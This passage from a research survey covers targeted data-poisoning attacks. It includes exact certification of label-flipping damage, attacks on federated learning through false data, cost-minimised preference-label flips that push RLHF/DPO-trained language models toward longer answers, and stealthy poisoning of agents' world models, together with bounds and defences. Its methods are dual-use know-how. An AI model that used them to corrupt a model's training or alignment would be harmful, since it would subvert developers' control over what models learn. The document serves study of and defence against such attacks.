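Sosnin and colleagues tested how loose the boxes were by running simple attacks on a network that predicts household electricity use. The boxes were much larger than the spread of the poisoned training runs, which stayed close to the clean one. Stronger attacks might have narrowed this gap, so the test doesn't show how much of it comes from the method.

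### An exact answer for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this looseness by writing the whole attack as one optimisation problem. The unknowns are the attacker's changes, the weights after every training step and the predictions on the test set. Yes-or-no variables record which points the attacker changes and which side of the hinge loss's corner each point is on. The constraints reproduce every gradient step exactly, so each solution corresponds to a real training run on poisoned data.

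The threat model is nearly the same as before, with a fixed start and data order, but replacement points must come from a bounded range. A standard solver searches for working attacks, and the most damaging one it finds gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage. The solver also relaxes the constraints to calculate an upper bound that no attack can exceed. When the two bounds are equal, the worst possible damage is known exactly. If the solver runs out of time first, both bounds are still valid.

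The same constraints could be used to determine whether a particular target is reachable. The solver would minimise the distance between the final weights and the target. If it reached a distance of zero, it would also have found a poison set that produces the target, while a proven minimum above zero would show that no such set exists. The answer would apply only to the specific training run being analysed, but that run could stop before the gradient reaches zero, a case the reachability threshold doesn't cover.

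Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who changes training labels to alter the prediction for one test point. They prove that computing a dataset's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They calculate lower and upper bounds instead.

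Sosnin and colleagues tested their exact method only on models with a single linear layer. One dataset, Halfmoons, has 100 training points in two interlocking crescents, and they expanded each point to nine features. Within an hour, the solver could prove the worst case for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion to flip six. Beyond five, the solver still gave a valid limit on the damage.

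On a diabetes dataset with 320 training points, Sosnin and colleagues found the best attack for an attacker who could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each. The attack kept the training loss oscillating, so the model didn't settle. The earlier enclosure methods gave only trivial guarantees in all of these experiments, such as a certified accuracy of 0%, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets. A certified accuracy of 0% therefore doesn't always mean that the model is vulnerable, because the method may be loose.

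### Certified budgets and successful attacks

Researchers can attack much larger models than these methods can certify. Gradient canceling damaged a ResNet-18 trained from scratch at a poison ratio of 0.03. The box enclosures covered only the dense layers of much smaller image networks, and the exact certificates covered only linear models.

The certificates cover only flipped labels, so the certified shares, 10% of a batch for the retinal scans and 5% of the dataset for Halfmoons, are not directly comparable to the 3% in that attack. Label flipping does little harm to neural networks, so these guarantees leave out the most damaging attacks. Deep Partition Aggregation covers stronger attackers and larger networks, but only if the victim trains many separate models.

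For linear models, the damage attacks do can come much closer to the certified limit, as it did in the 2017 tests on image data with an idealised filter.

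## Target models in federated, preference-based and world-model training, 2022 to 2026

In the attacks described so far, one victim trains one model on one dataset. Researchers have since used target models against federated systems, which combine model updates from many users, as well as language models trained on human preferences and agents that learn to predict their surroundings. The attacker still chooses the target first, but the data the attacker can supply and the evidence that training can reach the target differ in each case.

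### One user's pull on a shared model

In federated learning, many users train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current global model, the users compute updates from their own data, and the server combines the updates. A dishonest user can send false updates, or follow the rules but train on false data. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that under certain conditions false data can do the same harm as false updates, a threat critics had called unrealistic because the participants are often trustworthy machines.

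In their setting, each user $n$ has a local model $\theta_n$ in addition to the global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[L_n(\theta_n) + \lambda\|\rho-\theta_n\|^2\Big]$$

where $L_n$ is the total loss on that user's data and the second term keeps the local models close to the global one. The main assumption is that a user who labels enough data with some preferred model will, with high probability, get a local model very close to it, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this for linear and logistic regression.

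That property is meant to reward honest users, but it also lets an attacker make the system learn an invented local model, which then pulls the global model toward it. One theorem shows that, with convex losses and a constant learning rate, if a user can reach a target with a convergent series of false updates, the user can also get as close to it as desired with false data. A second theorem shows that such updates exist for every target if the penalty is the squared one above, the loss is smooth, the learning rate is small and users fully retrain their local models in each round. Together, the theorems prove that targets are reachable under these conditions, but they put no upper limit on how much data the attacker needs.

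Suppose ten honest users each have so much data that their local models stay at $w = 1$. The squared penalty makes the global model the average of all the local models. An eleventh user who wants a global weight of −0.5 needs a local weight of −15.5, since $(10 - 15.5)/11 = -0.5$. With 100 honest users, the local weight must be −150.5.

In linear regression, a single data point can make the attacker's local model whatever the attack requires, much as a single point can produce any target in ordinary least squares. But the point's input grows in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number, so a simple outlier check could detect it. With inputs of ordinary size, the attack takes on the order of $N^2$ points.

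Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with ten honest users, who had 6,000 images each. The target model labels each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. One attacker with 2,000 invented images made the global model mislabel digits in this way. The poison ratio was 0.033, but the attacker had more influence than this suggests, because the penalty gives each user a separate influence on the global model regardless of how much data they hold. The images also had pixel values outside the normal range. A version with valid pixels worked equally well but needed many more images.

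Penalizing the distance $\|\rho-\theta_n\|$ instead of its square gives much better protection, because no user can then pull on the global model with a force greater than $\lambda$. In the example with eleven users, the global weight becomes the median of the local weights and stays at 1. On MNIST, the false updates that had taken over the global model failed against this penalty, though a better attack might have more effect.

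No way of combining the updates can fully remove an attacker's influence when honest users disagree. If $F$ of the $N$ users are dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model will be closer to the honest average than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With one attacker among eleven users, this limit is a tenth of that disagreement. The result was already known for false updates, and the equivalence extends it to false data. The limit matters most in areas like content moderation, where honest users hold very different views.

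The theory doesn't cover whole neural networks, because different weights can compute the same function, which makes the "preferred model" ambiguous. It does apply to a final linear layer on top of fixed layers, if the attacker can create inputs that produce chosen features. The tests on frozen feature extractors showed how much having to create such inputs can reduce the damage from an attack.

### The fewest flipped preferences

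Developers often finish training a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these choices are used to train a reward model that scores answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly without moving too far from a reference version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum in theory. In both cases the target is a policy, meaning the probability the language model gives each possible answer.

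In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask how few preference labels an annotator must flip to produce a target policy if the annotator can't change the prompts or answers. Since a reward function determines the optimal policy, the attacker can target a reward function instead. The main theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model, so only the weights $r$ change during training.

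This is logistic regression again. Let $\phi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that annotators prefer the first answer. The gradient condition is

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(p_i - \sigma(r^\top\phi_i)\big) = 0$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The labels affect the result only through the sum of $p_i\phi_i$, so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. If $q_i$ are the labels from an existing attack, the cheapest equivalent change $z$ solves

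$$\min_z \sum_i |z_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i\phi_i = \sum_i (q_i-p_i)\phi_i,\qquad 0\le p_i+z_i\le 1$$

This problem is convex, and a standard solver can find its true minimum.

For example, take four comparisons and a single feature. In three of them the preferred answer scores 1 higher on the feature, and in the fourth it scores 3 higher. Flipping the first three labels gives a reward weight of zero, so the reward model no longer favours either answer. Flipping only the fourth label has the same effect.

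The bounds depend only on $d$, the projection of the label change onto the space spanned by the features, because the rest of the change does not affect training. At least $\|d\|^2/\max_i|d_i|$ flips are necessary, and $\sum_i|d_i|$ are enough if the labels $p_i + d_i$ are all valid probabilities. Otherwise, the general upper bound is weaker, and when the existing attack uses only labels of 0 and 1, it is no lower than the number of flips in that attack. In the example, $d$ is (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.75), which gives bounds of 1 and 1.5.

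In this idealised setting, the attacker can reach every reward function that the model can express, because setting each $p_i$ to $\sigma(r^\top\phi_i)$ makes the gradient zero. But the proof requires fractional labels, which in practice means annotating the same comparison many times. With only one annotation per comparison, the attacker has to round each label to 0 or 1 and may miss the target. The theory also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. If the features change during training, several reward models may fit equally well, and the theory gives only the minimum number of flips needed to make the target one of them.

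Kusaka and colleagues tested the method outside these assumptions by training whole language models of up to 13 billion parameters with DPO. They started from RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make answers longer, then reduced the number of flips. The last two columns show how much longer the answers became.

| Dataset and model | Fewer flips | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, fewer flips |
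|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2 7B | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2 13B | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2 7B | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2 13B | 20% | 163% | 127% |

On HH-RLHF, using fewer flips weakened the attack at least roughly in proportion. With 30% fewer flips, the attack lost half its effect on Phi-3.5-mini. On the 13B model, the effect fell by about the same share as the number of flips. A comparison with randomly undoing the same number of flips would show whether the optimisation helped. Answer length also doesn't measure how close the model came to the target policy. On a third dataset, with about 3,000 training comparisons, the method didn't reduce the number of flips, as expected when there are more features than comparisons.

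An attacker who can write new comparisons has more freedom. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) had already derived upper and lower bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to bring RLHF or DPO within a chosen distance of a target policy. They assume the attacker can write a pair of answers with any desired feature difference. The constant 0.2785 from the reachability threshold reappears in their analysis because the preference loss is logistic. Their results suggest that when the target is far from the reference policy, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference under attack than RLHF does.

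*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of label flips an attacker needs, similar to the bounds for linear classifiers. If $g$ is the gradient that the flips must cancel at the target, the attacker needs at least $\|g\|/(2\beta)$ flips, where $\beta$ is a scale factor in the training loss. The paper assumes that some set of flips reaches the target. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which tests defences, instead fixes the number of flips and moves the target closer to the reference policy if they aren't enough to reach it.

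### A false model of the world

Some agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The agent simulates many sequences of actions and starts the one with the best predicted outcome. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a two-step attack on such agents. The attacker first searches for a target world model that leads to bad plans while its predictions stay close to reality, then alters recorded outcomes in the data the victim uses for fine-tuning.

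Hu and colleagues steer the clean model towards the target with gradient matching rather than gradient canceling, so their method does not test whether training would stop at the target, though they do measure how close the model gets.

The main victim learned from a million clean transitions (records of a state, an action and the next state) and then from 5,000 more. The attacker could alter 10% of the second set but not add to it, which left 4,500 clean transitions and 500 altered ones. The table gives the agent's average return, or total reward, on four of the 12 simulated tasks, with lower returns meaning more damage. The random attack replaces the chosen target with random changes to the true outcomes, and the last column gives the return when the target model is installed directly.

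| Task | Clean | Random attack | Chosen target | Target installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |

The attack with a chosen target did more damage than the random attack on 10 of the 12 tasks, though sometimes only slightly. The settings for these attacks were chosen mainly for concealment. On the walking task, weakening the concealment penalty lowered the return to 521, and altering 30% of the transitions lowered it to 242, with large differences between episodes.

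Even with 30% altered and a much weaker penalty, the induced model remained far from the target on that task. The average difference between their predictions fell only from 0.15 to 0.11. As with gradient canceling, much of the damage seems to happen well before the model reaches the target.

Some targets were also harder to approach than others. On the walking task, poisoning caused much of the damage that installing the target models directly did, but it fell clearly short on a task where a simulated hand twirls a pen. Hu and colleagues point out that their search for a target ignores how easily altered data can produce it, a weakness shared by the searches for damaging classifiers.

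Filtering with TRIM, which discards the transitions that fit worst, lowered the return on the walking task from 521 to 183, perhaps because it removed clean data. Adding clean data helped a little. The return was 679 when the same 500 altered transitions were among 25,000.

In the main experiments, the attacker edits the network's internal representation of each state. An attacker who controls only sensor recordings would have to find recordings that produce those representations. In a preliminary test with raw observations and a victim that used a different encoder, the average return on the soccer task fell from 1,380 to 1,115, but returns varied between episodes by more than that difference.

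### Real-world use

The experiments in these three areas used simulations or models that the researchers had trained themselves. They show what an attacker could do under the stated assumptions, but don't document anyone using a target model against a deployed system. Farhadkhani and colleagues mention the billions of fake accounts that Facebook removed in 2019, but creating fake accounts doesn't require a target model.

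Assumptions about what the attacker knows are most realistic in federated learning. A user needs only the learning rates and the successive global models to compute false updates, and the server already sends those models to every participant. Kusaka and colleagues assume the attacker has the whole labelled dataset, while a single annotator might see only a small part of it. The main attack on world models requires the ability to change the agent's recorded experience, as well as access to the victim's weights and training loss, which is plausible for a model with public weights.
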